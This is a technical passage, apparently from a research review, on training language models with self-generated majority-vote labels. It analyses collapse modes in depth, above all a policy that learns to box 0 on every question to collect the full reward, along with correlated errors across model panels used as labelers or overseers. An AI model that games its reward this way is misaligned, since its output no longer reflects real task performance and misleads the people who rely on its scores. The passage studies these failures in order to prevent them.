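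A habit such as boxing 0 can receive an update from every question in the batch. The two-answer model can describe it if $p$ now stands for the probability that the policy boxes the result of its own working, on every question. Suppose that something in training lowers the log-odds by 0.3 per step, perhaps because the habit is easier to learn than the mathematics. With a step size of 1, a label can change the log-odds by at most 0.5, and by exactly 0.3 when $p$ is 10 or 90 percent. If the label always favours the worked-out result, a policy that starts above 10 percent therefore settles at 90 percent. If the label is the policy's own vote, the policy settles at 90 percent only if it starts above 50 percent, and if it starts below 50 percent it ends up boxing 0 every time.

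The separate label moves the point of no return from 50 to 10 percent. With groups of eight, the points are about 17 and 83 percent instead of 10 and 90, because some groups contain only one of the two answers. If the push towards the habit were stronger than 0.5, no label could counteract it.

When the rollouts contain more than two different answers, 0 can win the vote well before it makes up half of them. If the worked-out answers to a hard question are so scattered that the most common one makes up 15 percent of the rollouts, 0 wins with 16 percent. Training would then begin to reward answering 0 on the hardest questions while still discouraging it on easy ones, which may be why Shafayat and colleagues saw collapse sooner on harder data.

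### How long a slow teacher's label lasts

For a rough estimate of the lag, treat the teacher's log-odds as a moving average of the policy's, although the method actually averages weights. If the policy has collapsed to log-odds of $-L$ and stays there, while the teacher starts at $+M$, the teacher's log-odds after $k$ steps are

$$-L + (L+M)\,\alpha^k$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of its old weights that the teacher keeps at each step. The label changes when this reaches zero. Suppose the policy gives 142 only 5 percent of the time. The table shows how many steps the label would last at the start, middle and end of the schedule that Zhang and colleagues use.

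| Teacher's initial preference for 142 | $\alpha$ = 0.99 | $\alpha$ = 0.995 | $\alpha$ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13 steps | 26 steps | about 1,300 steps |
| 95% | 69 steps | 138 steps | about 6,900 steps |

The teacher's doubtful labels are lost about five times sooner than its confident ones. Hard questions therefore get the least protection, because their correct answers seldom have a large lead. Improvements take just as long to reach the labels, so the schedule is best suited to runs in which good changes come early and bad ones late. If the policy began boxing 0 in the first 50 steps, many of the teacher's labels could become 0 too.

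### A policy that answers 0 to everything

A policy that gives 0 as its boxed answer to every question earns the full majority-vote reward. The same policy is a useful test of the other schemes, because if it earns full reward under another scheme, that scheme has the same bad optimum, even if that optimum is hard to reach.

Exchanging labels between two wordings of a question fails this test because the policy gives 0 as its boxed answer to both. Models that label one another also fail if they have all learned to answer 0 every time. If only one model has learned this and a separate model supplies its labels, it gets no reward except on the few questions where the label happens to be 0.

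RLCCF, in which four models vote on a shared label, can fail even earlier because it weights each model's votes by the model's self-consistency. A model that always boxes 0 is perfectly consistent, so its 16 rollouts count as 16 votes. If each of the other three models gives the correct answer, 142, in 6 of its 16 rollouts, their 18 correct rollouts count as 6.75 votes, and 0 becomes the label for all four. The other three would each have to give the correct answer in more than about 58 percent of their rollouts to outvote it. Without the weights, 142 would win by 18 votes to 16.

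Running programs to check answers doesn't necessarily help either. T³RL gives rollouts extra votes if a program confirms their answer, but if every rollout answers 0, then 0 still wins the vote. A formal proof is a stricter test, since Lean won't accept a proof that the answer is 0 when it isn't, unless the question was mistranslated.

A frozen teacher passes the test, and so does an outside model that isn't being trained and still answers properly. A slow teacher passes at first but fails once its weights have followed the policy's weights far enough. Using a slow teacher therefore makes the bad optimum harder to reach but doesn't remove it.

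| Source of the label | How fast it follows the policy | Does always answering 0 pay? | What limits improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own vote | At once | Yes | Whichever answer takes the lead early |
| The policy's vote on a rewording | At once | Yes | Mistakes that survive rewording |
| The policy's vote, weighted by executed programs | At once | Yes, if all rollouts agree | Correct answers missing from the rollouts, and faulty programs |
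| A slowly updated teacher | With a lag | Only after the teacher has followed | The lag, and mistakes the teacher started with |
| A frozen teacher or stored labels | Never | No | The starting model's vote |
| Models trained alongside the policy | Indirectly, by learning from its labels | If they do the same, or if a weighted vote lets it win | Mistakes the models share |
| An untrained outside model | Never | No | The outside model's accuracy |
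| A formal proof of the policy's majority answer | The proposed answer at once, the proof check never | No, if the translation is faithful | Which answers the system can translate and prove |

Training does not restore a fully collapsed policy, even when the constant answer receives no reward, because GRPO provides no learning signal when all the rewards in a group are equal, whether they are all 0 or all 1. A frozen teacher can therefore supply the correct label for every question and still have no effect. The correction nearly disappears well before collapse is complete, since when 1 percent of the policy's rollouts are correct, 92 percent of groups of eight contain no correct rollout.

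The KL penalty would still act on such a policy, but in Co-rewarding-II it is weak and pulls the policy towards the teacher, whose weights are moving towards the policy's. A separate label therefore has to take effect while the policy still gives varied answers.

### How accurate the labels are during training

Zhang and colleagues found that label accuracy rises steadily with the slow teacher and stays nearly flat with the frozen one. It rises briefly with majority voting, then falls almost to zero.

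The share of correct labels falls to nearly zero, which is more than a separate feedback loop on each question could explain. Such loops would mostly lock in whichever answer first led on each question, so the share would stay near where it started, about a quarter for Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k. The policy must also have switched to wrong answers on questions where the correct answer had been ahead.

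Isolated loops don't explain the rise under the slow teacher either. The teacher begins as a copy of the policy, so its label is usually the answer the policy already gives most often. Its labels can improve substantially only if what the policy learns on some questions carries over to others. Both curves therefore suggest that learning spreads between questions, whether it is a better method, as under the slow teacher, or a shortcut, as in the other case.

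Labels that can't change quickly with the policy favour solving the problem over a shortcut such as always boxing 0. Under the frozen teacher's labels, solving every problem correctly would earn the reward on about a quarter of them, while always boxing 0 would earn it only where the label is 0. Copying the teacher's mistakes would earn more than either, but many of those mistakes have little in common, so the policy can't learn them as a single habit.

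Under majority voting, the reward soon reaches its maximum, while with the slow teacher it climbs gradually, much as it does with an answer key. Zhang and colleagues also found that responses became short under majority voting, grew longer with an answer key, and stayed at a moderate length with the slow teacher.

In *Co-RL*, majority voting becomes unstable and collapses in long runs, while accuracy stays stable when two separate models give each other labels. Two models from the same family soon agree on most questions, while two from different families keep disagreeing on more of them. Once two models agree on nearly everything, they behave like a single model voting on its own answers. The pair from different families is also more accurate for most of the run.

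In the simplest test of separation, Shafayat and colleagues used majority answers stored before training as the labels. This run was more stable than one that took fresh majority votes during training, and it performed comparably. They conclude that updating the labels may bring little benefit and can itself cause instability.

Zhang and colleagues' updated teacher beat a frozen one on nearly every score, which seems to contradict this, but the two experiments have different baselines. Shafayat and colleagues compare fixed labels with the policy's current vote, which changes as soon as the policy does, while Zhang and colleagues compare them with labels from a slowly updated teacher. Zhang and colleagues' frozen teacher also scored roughly the same as majority voting for Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO-14k. Fixed labels thus seem to make training more stable than fresh votes do, with little loss in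 performance, and slow updating recovers some of the improvement lost by fixing the labels.

Fixed labels limit the policy's accuracy on the training questions, since a policy that matched every label would be exactly as accurate there as the starting model's vote. The policy can still improve, because the vote is usually more accurate than a single answer, and the policy may do better on new questions than expected from the accuracy of its labels.

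### Labels from the model's own distribution

A frozen copy can't supply an answer that the starting model doesn't already favour. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to all majority-vote rewards. They accept that filtering doubtful labels or intervening before a wrong majority becomes entrenched reduces the bias, but point out that the reward still depends on the model's own distribution of answers. They think changing the training settings can delay the failure but provides no external anchor. They count Co-rewarding among these methods, even though two of them, Zizhuo Zhang and Bo Han, helped develop it.

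Their survey also describes a case in which the evaluator collapses instead of the policy. SPELL trains a model to both produce and verify answers. When the verifier learned only from its own majority votes, its errors could build up until it labelled every answer correct, which is the verifier's equivalent of boxing 0. SPELL limits this by checking the verifier against fixed rules on questions where they can settle the answer.

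A teacher copy adds no new information, as the objection says, so it can't correct a mistake that the starting model makes consistently. Teaching the model something it didn't know requires an outside source. But collapse is largely a loss of abilities the model already had, and preventing that loss doesn't require one. The policy that works out 142 and then gives 0 as its boxed answer needs no new mathematics, and a copy from before it started doing this can label the answer as wrong.

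A theoretical result might seem to promise more. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated training on a model's own judgement reliably converges, even from a poor start. Their reward is the log-probability that the current model assigns to a response, so there is no vote. They measure the model's uncertainty with a condition number,

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

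where $y^*(x)$ is the model's own most likely response to prompt $x$. For a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90 percent, the fraction is about 38,000. Under assumptions that include a clear gap between the most likely response and the next, the effect of a high initial $\kappa$ shrinks exponentially with the number of training rounds. With enough samples per round, the final model is then nearly certain of its most likely response to most prompts.

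This helps to explain the early gains, because concentrating on a model's most likely response raises accuracy if that response is right more often than a random sample. But the guarantee doesn't cover whether that response is correct. An exact update raises every probability to the same power, greater than 1, and rescales the results, so the ranking never changes. With a power of 2, a wrong response at 55 percent and a correct one at 45 become 60 and 40 after one round, 69 and 31 after two, and 83 and 17 after three.

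Fu and colleagues describe the result as a safeguard against collapse, in which a flawed initial model might amplify its own biases. It does protect against a model that remains too uncertain to settle on any response, but a model that always gives 0 as its boxed answer, with certainty, has a condition number of 1, the best possible value.

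## What happens when the views make the same mistake

A second view can correct the policy only where the two disagree. If both answer 109 to the continued fraction question, where the correct answer is 142, cross-labelling rewards 109 just as a majority vote would. The damage depends partly on how often this happens and partly on whether the mistakes on different questions are related. Because a policy trains on many questions at once, unrelated mistakes push its weights in different directions and largely cancel, while mistakes that reward the same habit add up.

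### How often every view gives the same wrong answer

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu derives a formula for the *shared-error floor*, the share of questions on which all views give the same wrong answer. The formula depends on the number of views $M$, their average accuracy $a$, their error correlation $\rho$, and the *pull* $s$, which is the probability that a view that answers incorrectly gives the most popular wrong answer instead of one of its own.

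The model behind the formula gives each question a difficulty, expressed as the probability that any one view answers it correctly. These probabilities average $a$ and vary just enough between questions to produce the correlation $\rho$. On a given question the views then answer independently. They all make the same mistake if all of them are wrong and all of them fall for the popular answer:

$$\text{Floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

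For two views this simplifies to

$$s^2\left[(1-a)^2+\rho\,a(1-a)\right]$$

The bracket is the share of questions on which both views are wrong. Its first term is the share that independent errors would produce, and its second is the excess due to correlation. The table applies the formula to two views that are each right 70 percent of the time. The last column assumes that wrong answers other than the popular one never match.

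| Error correlation | Pull | Both wrong | Same wrong answer (floor) | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 13.2% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 21.6% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 13.2% | 8.4% | 13.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 21.6% | 13.8% | 18.3% |

Here the pull affects the floor far more than the correlation does. Tripling the correlation adds less than a percentage point to the floor when the pull is weak, while raising the pull from 0.3 to 0.8 multiplies the floor by seven. Going from two views to four would lower the floor from 1.2 to 0.03 percent in the mildest case, but only from 13.8 to 6.4 percent in the worst. A wrong answer can win a vote without unanimous support, so adding views reduces the floor faster than it reduces the number of wrong labels.

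Liu measured the floor for the same panel of Qwen, DeepSeek, Claude and Kimi models that supplied the error correlation of 0.47.

| Benchmark | Questions | Predicted floor | Measured floor | Panel unanimous | Unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 93.5% | 1.5% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 85.0% | 0.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 2.2% | 4.0% | 53.4% | 7.5% |
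| AIME 2024 | 30 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 1.6% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| GPQA | 198 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 13.1% | 23.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 1,000 | 15.5% | 14.3% | 48.0% | 29.8% |

The results only partly support Liu's conclusion that models share few mistakes in mathematics and more in science, since the floor is higher on the olympiad problems than on GPQA. The zero on AIME comes from only 60 problems, 16 of which the panel answered unanimously, so the true floor could be as high as 5 percent. For training, the last column is more informative than the floor. The panel rarely agrees on GPQA, and nearly a quarter of the answers it does agree on are wrong.

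Liu attributes the high floor on MMLU-Pro to its ten-option format, saying it forces wrong answers to coincide. But if four models chose at random among the nine wrong options, they would all agree only 0.14 percent of the time. Most of the floor must come from wrong options that models are especially likely to choose.

The close fit on MMLU-Pro also required a correction. With a single number for the pull, the formula predicted a floor of 41.1 percent. Liu then gave each of several popular wrong answers its own share, which lowered the prediction to 15.5 percent. But including additional popular answers can only raise the predicted floor, and leaving out the last two of the reported shares (75, 21 and 4 percent) gives almost the same result. The improvement must therefore come from a lower estimate of the main answer's pull.

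Liu read all six GPQA questions on which the panel gave a unanimous answer that was graded wrong. On two of them the panel was right, but the grader did not recognise the form of the answer. Correcting those two grades lowers the floor to 2.0 percent. On the other four, the models shared a convention or an assumption. They gave an enthalpy of formation as 1,900 kilojoules per mole where the answer key had 11.44 kilojoules per gram. They attributed an absorption line to the hydrogen gas that usually produces it, counted 2,500 revolutions in a particle accelerator instead of 3,536, and left out the same details of a molecule's three-dimensional structure.

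### Choosing answers by agreement

When models share few mistakes, their agreement is a good guide to the right answer. Liu had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each question and compared ways of choosing one. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method chose a correct solution. "Best possible" is the percentage of questions with at least one correct solution among the 12.

| Benchmark | Qwen's own majority | Qwen scoring its solutions | Agreement with the panel | Best possible |
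|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| MATH-500 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |

The panel also did at least as well as four models trained specifically to grade solutions. On MATH-500, for example, those four models chose correctly 92.8 to 95.6 percent of the time.

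Some of the panel's advantage comes from having stronger members. When the four models answered AIME 2024 directly, leaving out Claude or Kimi lowered the panel's accuracy from 70 to 50 percent, while leaving out Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77. Liu controlled for this by comparing mixed panels with single models voting among their own samples, matched for average accuracy. The mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, but the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA. So most of the evidence that panels choose better because their members make different errors, and not just because some members are stronger, comes from the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

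### Whether stronger models err more alike

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

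These percentages count only questions that both models got wrong, so they reflect the popularity of certain wrong answers more than error correlation. Two models would agree at a rate of 60 percent if each, when wrong, independently picked the most popular wrong option about three quarters of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two.

More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the four-option questions, this rate of agreement was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2 points higher when they shared a developer. In the larger collection, higher accuracy added 5 points, a shared developer added 7 and a shared architecture added 8.

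Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in more than 100 models with downloadable weights, even when they compared only models from different developers. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure in Goel and colleagues' paper subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+\frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{n-1}$$

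Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the models' accuracies, and $n$ is the number of options. Two models that are right 70 percent of the time on four-option questions would agree on 52 percent of them by chance. If they agree on 76 percent, they score 0.5. The full measure uses each model's probability for every option, not just its final choice.

Faulty answer keys may exaggerate the trend. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" option. On six of them, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors. But the same analysis found that most keys were right, so faulty keys are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Another explanation is that strong models make few careless mistakes,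 so their remaining errors are mainly on questions with a tempting wrong answer.

Even if stronger models make more similar mistakes, they may share fewer mistakes in total. Suppose two models improve from 70 to 90 percent accuracy while their error correlation rises from 0.47 to 0.6 and the pull from 0.6 to 0.8. By Liu's formula, the floor falls from 6.8 to 4.1 percent of questions. But shared mistakes now make up 41 percent of each model's errors, up from 23 percent, so comparing the two models reveals a smaller share of their remaining errors.

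*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. The 87 percent figure is stronger evidence of shared mistakes than the vote's result, because a vote that includes weaker models can score lower than the best model even when the models don't share mistakes.

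In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini have an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Errors can be correlated even if the models share no misconceptions, because every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction when something surprising happens. Three forecasters who always gave the correct probabilities would have an error correlation of 1.

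There is fairly good evidence that stronger models make more similar mistakes, at least on multiple-choice questions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found the opposite pattern in how far responses drifted. Across 62 tasks, the deviations of the two best models had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. However, the result for strong models comes from a single pair, and the study didn't measure whether answers were wrong.

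### How much a different model family helps

The obvious remedy is to take the second view from another developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models and true-or-false claims. A false claim allows only one mistake, which is to accept it, so the pull is always 1. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, both accept the same one at a rate of

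$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Simple classifiers extracted the verdicts from the models' internal activations. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. With another type of classifier, it was 8.4 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so whether two models share a family is a poor guide to how often both will accept a false claim.

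If both models accept 20 percent of false claims, then under the formula, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Lowering both error rates to 17 percent, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces that share to 8.0 percent. A small loss of accuracy can therefore cancel the benefit of using a less similar model.

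Liu's correlations also give weak support to using models from different families. The average correlation is 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 between models from different developers, but this small gap comes entirely from AIME 2024. On the other four benchmarks, both averages are 0.49.

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli (2026) that nine leading models used as judges are worth about two independent votes. The usual formula for the value of $n$ equally correlated votes, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, gives 1.9 votes for nine models at Liu's average correlation of 0.47. At that correlation, the total can't exceed $1/\rho$, or 2.1 votes, however many models are added.

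### When wrong labels cancel

GRPO adds up the updates from a whole batch of questions and applies them to one set of weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that, in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution caused less than 1 percent of the change in the policy's output on that question.

A wrong label has little effect on the question it belongs to. In one training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions from which the policy could have learned under gold rewards. The update from majority-vote labels should still have made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of them, because the rest of the batch outweighed the wrong label.

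To compare sources of labels, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every response, which let them calculate the update that any set of rewards would have produced from the same responses. They measured the cosine between this update and the gold update, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and negative for opposing ones. Two gold updates from different questions also differ somewhat in direction, so the researchers corrected for this variation. On five models from two families, the corrected cosine between the majority-vote and gold updates was 1.00 to 1.01, with values above 1 due to sampling error.

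They split the majority-vote update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}}+E$$

A positive $\beta$ only makes the step smaller, while $E$ turns it in another direction. Let $R$ be the length of $E$ relative to the gold update. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ questions in a batch have wrong labels, then

$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,c_e}{1+(B-1)\,c_g}$$

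where $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the error and the gold update for one question. The *coherence* $c_e$ is the average alignment between the errors on two different questions, and $c_g$ is the same for gold updates.

Suppose half of the labels are wrong, $\beta$ is 0, errors are as large as gold updates, and $c_g$ is 0.02, close to the measured value. If the errors have no coherence, a batch of 256 questions produces an update 16 degrees away from the gold one, and a batch ten times as large reduces the angle to 6 degrees. If the errors are as coherent as the gold updates, the angle is 28 degrees with the smaller batch and 27 with the larger. The measured coherence of majority-vote errors before training was 0.0002 to 0.0004, about what a random reward produces.

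Wilson and colleagues then flipped a share of the gold rewards. Some flips were random, and others followed a rule that marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as correct. The table shows the corrected cosine with the gold update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Share of rewards flipped | Random flips | Flips by the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
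| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rewards is flipped at random, the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to $1-2\varepsilon$ of its original size, or 40 percent when 30 percent of the rewards are wrong. Training moves slightly away from the correct answers when the length rule flips the same share, because every flip then favours shorter answers and the policy can learn to produce them.

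Giving 0 as the boxed answer to every question is another such habit, so a vote that rewards it produces errors that are consistent across questions. This agrees with the intervention results in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, where collapse followed a direction of change shared by the training problems.

In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) examined whether models tend to get certain questions wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern across 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Within a single model, independently drawn answers showed no pattern, but one appeared when all questions in a pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. So ordinary mistakes seem mostly specific to individual questions, but labelling every question under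 the same conditions can introduce errors that are shared across questions.

### What this means for second views

If wrong votes cancel this well, a second view that only corrects some labels may do little to improve the direction of training at first. It would be more useful later, once the policy's own votes start to reward a common habit, as long as the second view doesn't share it.

A second view can also introduce a consistent bias of its own. The cosine was 0.98 for a learned reward model and 0.97 for a confidence reward that controlled for response length, both reliably below 1. These rewards favour the same kind of response on every question. Gorbett and Shirazi's reward for text that another model can easily predict is similar, so its errors could be coherent too. The molar convention in Liu's GPQA example might also recur in every question that asks for a quantity per gram.

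The cancellation holds for single updates but doesn't make whole training runs equivalent. Wilson and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions, one with gold rewards and the other with rewards from a majority vote over 64 answers per question. They tested both models on MATH-500 after 20 steps.

| | Gain in single-answer accuracy | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 74.7% |
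| Majority-vote reward | +23.7 points | 77.2% |
| Gold reward | +26.2 points | 84.5% |

Majority-vote training achieves most of the gain in single-answer accuracy that training on the answer key does, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-vote accuracy. Of 66 hard problems outside the training set that had a wrong majority at the start, 13 had a correct one after training, about three times the rate expected from resampling alone. Training on the answer key corrects many more, and a second view with different mistakes could help most on these problems.

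Nobody has explained the gap, and doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close it. Errors from different steps were slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03 compared with 0.40 for gold updates, and over nine steps they accumulated a little faster than chance. The main comparison leaves out questions on which all rollouts get the same gold reward, although a majority vote still trains on many of them. Including these questions left the average direction almost unchanged but raised $R$ from 0.43 to 0.75, which means the update was noisier.

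These runs lasted 26 steps, and the analysis stops at step 20. The vote-trained policy's entropy was already rising sharply after step 15, and Wilson and colleagues did not study what followed. Their results therefore help explain the early success of majority voting, but they can't show that its errors would still cancel in a run that is about to collapse.

Wilson and colleagues also used a frozen copy of the starting model to label the policy's responses at step 20. The frozen copy's labels were almost as accurate as the policy's own votes (right on 33 percent of questions, against 35 percent), but they delivered only 63 percent of the gold part of the update, against 98 percent for the votes. Using a separate labeler evidently makes the update worse while the policy's votes are still working well. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a slowly updated teacher does better than a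 frozen one, though Wilson and colleagues didn't test a slowly updated teacher.

### Wrong labels that more rollouts can fix

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues give a formula for the two kinds of voting error, bad luck in sampling and a wrong answer that the policy favours (*population-majority bias*). For a question with two possible answers, let $B$ be 1 if the most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $V$ be the probability that a vote of $m$ rollouts misses the most likely answer. The probability of a wrong label is then

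$$U=B+(1-2B)\,V, \qquad V\le e^{-2m(q-1/2)^2}$$

where $q$ is the probability that a single rollout is correct. More rollouts make $V$ shrink towards zero, so $U$ approaches $B$. The table gives the probability of a wrong label for two such questions.

| Rollouts in the vote | Correct answer has probability 60% | Correct answer has probability 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 29% | 71% |
| 31 | 13% | 87% |
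| 101 | 2% | 98% |

Sampling more rollouts makes the label worse on the second question. The vote counts don't distinguish the two kinds of question, because 60 of 100 rollouts agree in both cases.

Adding a second view can change which answer would win a vote over unlimited rollouts. If one model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time and another does so 70 percent of the time, pooling equal numbers of their rollouts raises the correct answer's share to 55 percent, and more rollouts then make it more likely to win. If the other model is also correct 40 percent of the time, pooling changes nothing.

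Wang and colleagues saw both kinds of error in training. On AMC, voting over 32 or 64 rollouts instead of 16 made the labels and accuracy steadier. On AIME 2025, almost none of the labels for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct were right at any point, yet the share of rollouts that agreed with them rose to nearly 100 percent, and accuracy fell from 0.8 percent to zero. Co-rewarding-I, which rewords the questions and exchanges labels, also collapsed there, as did Wang and colleagues' own method, which reduces the influence of close votes.

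This run made up to 240 passes over 30 problems, so the same wrong labels kept recurring. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble in these conditions because repeated errors on the same questions are less likely to cancel out.

Across the 30 combinations of model and benchmark tested, Co-rewarding-I beat majority voting twice, tied five times (including two where both collapsed) and lost 23 times. On the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, both methods lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score from 39.5 to about 11 percent, while Wang and colleagues' method raised it to 45.3. Their method doesn't correct a stable wrong majority, so such a majority can't fully explain the drop. But their method also uses a different training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show that close votes caused the drop.

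### Measuring the overlap before training

Anyone planning to train on agreement can check for shared mistakes with a few hundred held-out labelled questions. The answers for each view should be generated the same way as in training. For example, if the training labels will be majority votes over eight rollouts, the test should also compare majority votes over eight rollouts, because voting removes scattered mistakes and leaves the stable ones.

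Suppose two views are each wrong on 90 of 300 questions, both are wrong on 50, and they give the same wrong answer on 30. The floor is 30/300, or 10 percent, and comparing the views fails to reveal one in three of each view's mistakes. The error correlation is (50/300 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.37, and the pull is about the square root of 30/50, or 0.77. In this case, finding a view that avoids the common mistakes would help more than finding one that fails on somewhat different questions.

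The count of matching wrong answers is the most useful single number. Overall agreement also rises when both views become more accurate, and error correlation ignores whether the wrong answers match. Goel and colleagues compare such measures and note that their own measure adjusts for accuracy and distinguishes different mistakes, which makes it better for comparing pairs of unequal strength.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often the views share an error. The six shared errors in 198 questions in Liu's GPQA test are compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 6.5 percent. Someone should also read the shared errors, since a third of Liu's were grading mistakes and reading them can reveal a common habit, such as using the same unit, giving the same final number or preferring short answers. Rotating the options in multiple-choice questions exposes a preference for a particular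 letter. Because training rewards agreement, shared errors can become more common, so the test is worth repeating during the run.

Even without labels, it is sometimes possible to prove that two models share at least a certain number of mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could show that at least 2 to 11 percent were. It misses the shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no check on unlabelled verdicts can do better.

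The most important quality in a second view is accuracy, followed by how much its mistakes differ from those of the first. Using different training data or a different method can help find a view that makes different mistakes, and Goel and colleagues found that complementary knowledge was important when a strong model learned from a weaker one's labels. Models from different developers may still make the same mistakes, so the overlap should be measured. The method should also suit the likely mistake, such as running a program to check arithmetic.

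The hardest cases are common misconceptions, conventions and tempting wrong options, because models can learn these from many independent sources. A stricter voting rule helps little with them. On MMLU-Pro, keeping only the questions on which all four of Liu's models agreed would still leave 30 percent of the labels wrong. For such subjects, the labelled questions are better used to find the topics where the views make the same mistakes. Those topics can then be labelled from an answer key or left out of the training set.

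## Judging whether the second view earned the gain

Test scores can rise even if the second view corrected no labels. The run may have used more questions or larger votes than its baseline, or the model may only have learned to finish its answers in the expected format. Separating these explanations takes several comparison runs, and few papers include all of them.

### Which comparisons to run

| Comparison run | What it shows |
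|---|---|
| The same questions and rewordings, each labelled by its own vote | Whether exchanging labels adds anything to the extra data |
| A majority vote with the same total number of rollouts | Whether a larger vote would have done as well |
| Random rewards | How far scores rise when the reward carries no information |
| Gold labels | How much better labels could have helped |
| The same runs with another model family | Whether the gain depends on one family's earlier training |

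Zhang and colleagues ran the first comparison for reworded questions and found that the extra wording accounted for nearly all of the gain on GSM8K. The second comparison matters because extra rollouts can improve a vote even without a second view. For example, if the policy answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time, going from 7 rollouts to 15 removes about a quarter of the wrong labels.

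A teacher copy allows an even closer comparison, with a teacher that copies the policy's current weights at every step. That run would need as many rollouts as Co-rewarding-II and differ only in that the teacher doesn't lag behind the policy, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one. They also used a KL penalty five times as strong for Co-rewarding-I as for the versions with a teacher (0.005 against 0.001), so differences between the versions may not come from the labels alone.

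The majority-voting baseline needs tuning too. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, mini-batch size and the number of rollouts strongly affected how long training with majority voting ran before collapsing. With the most stable settings, Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed only after about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data. The longest Co-rewarding runs were 330 steps. If a method with a second view outlasts a badly tuned baseline over 330 steps, the tuning may explain the difference.

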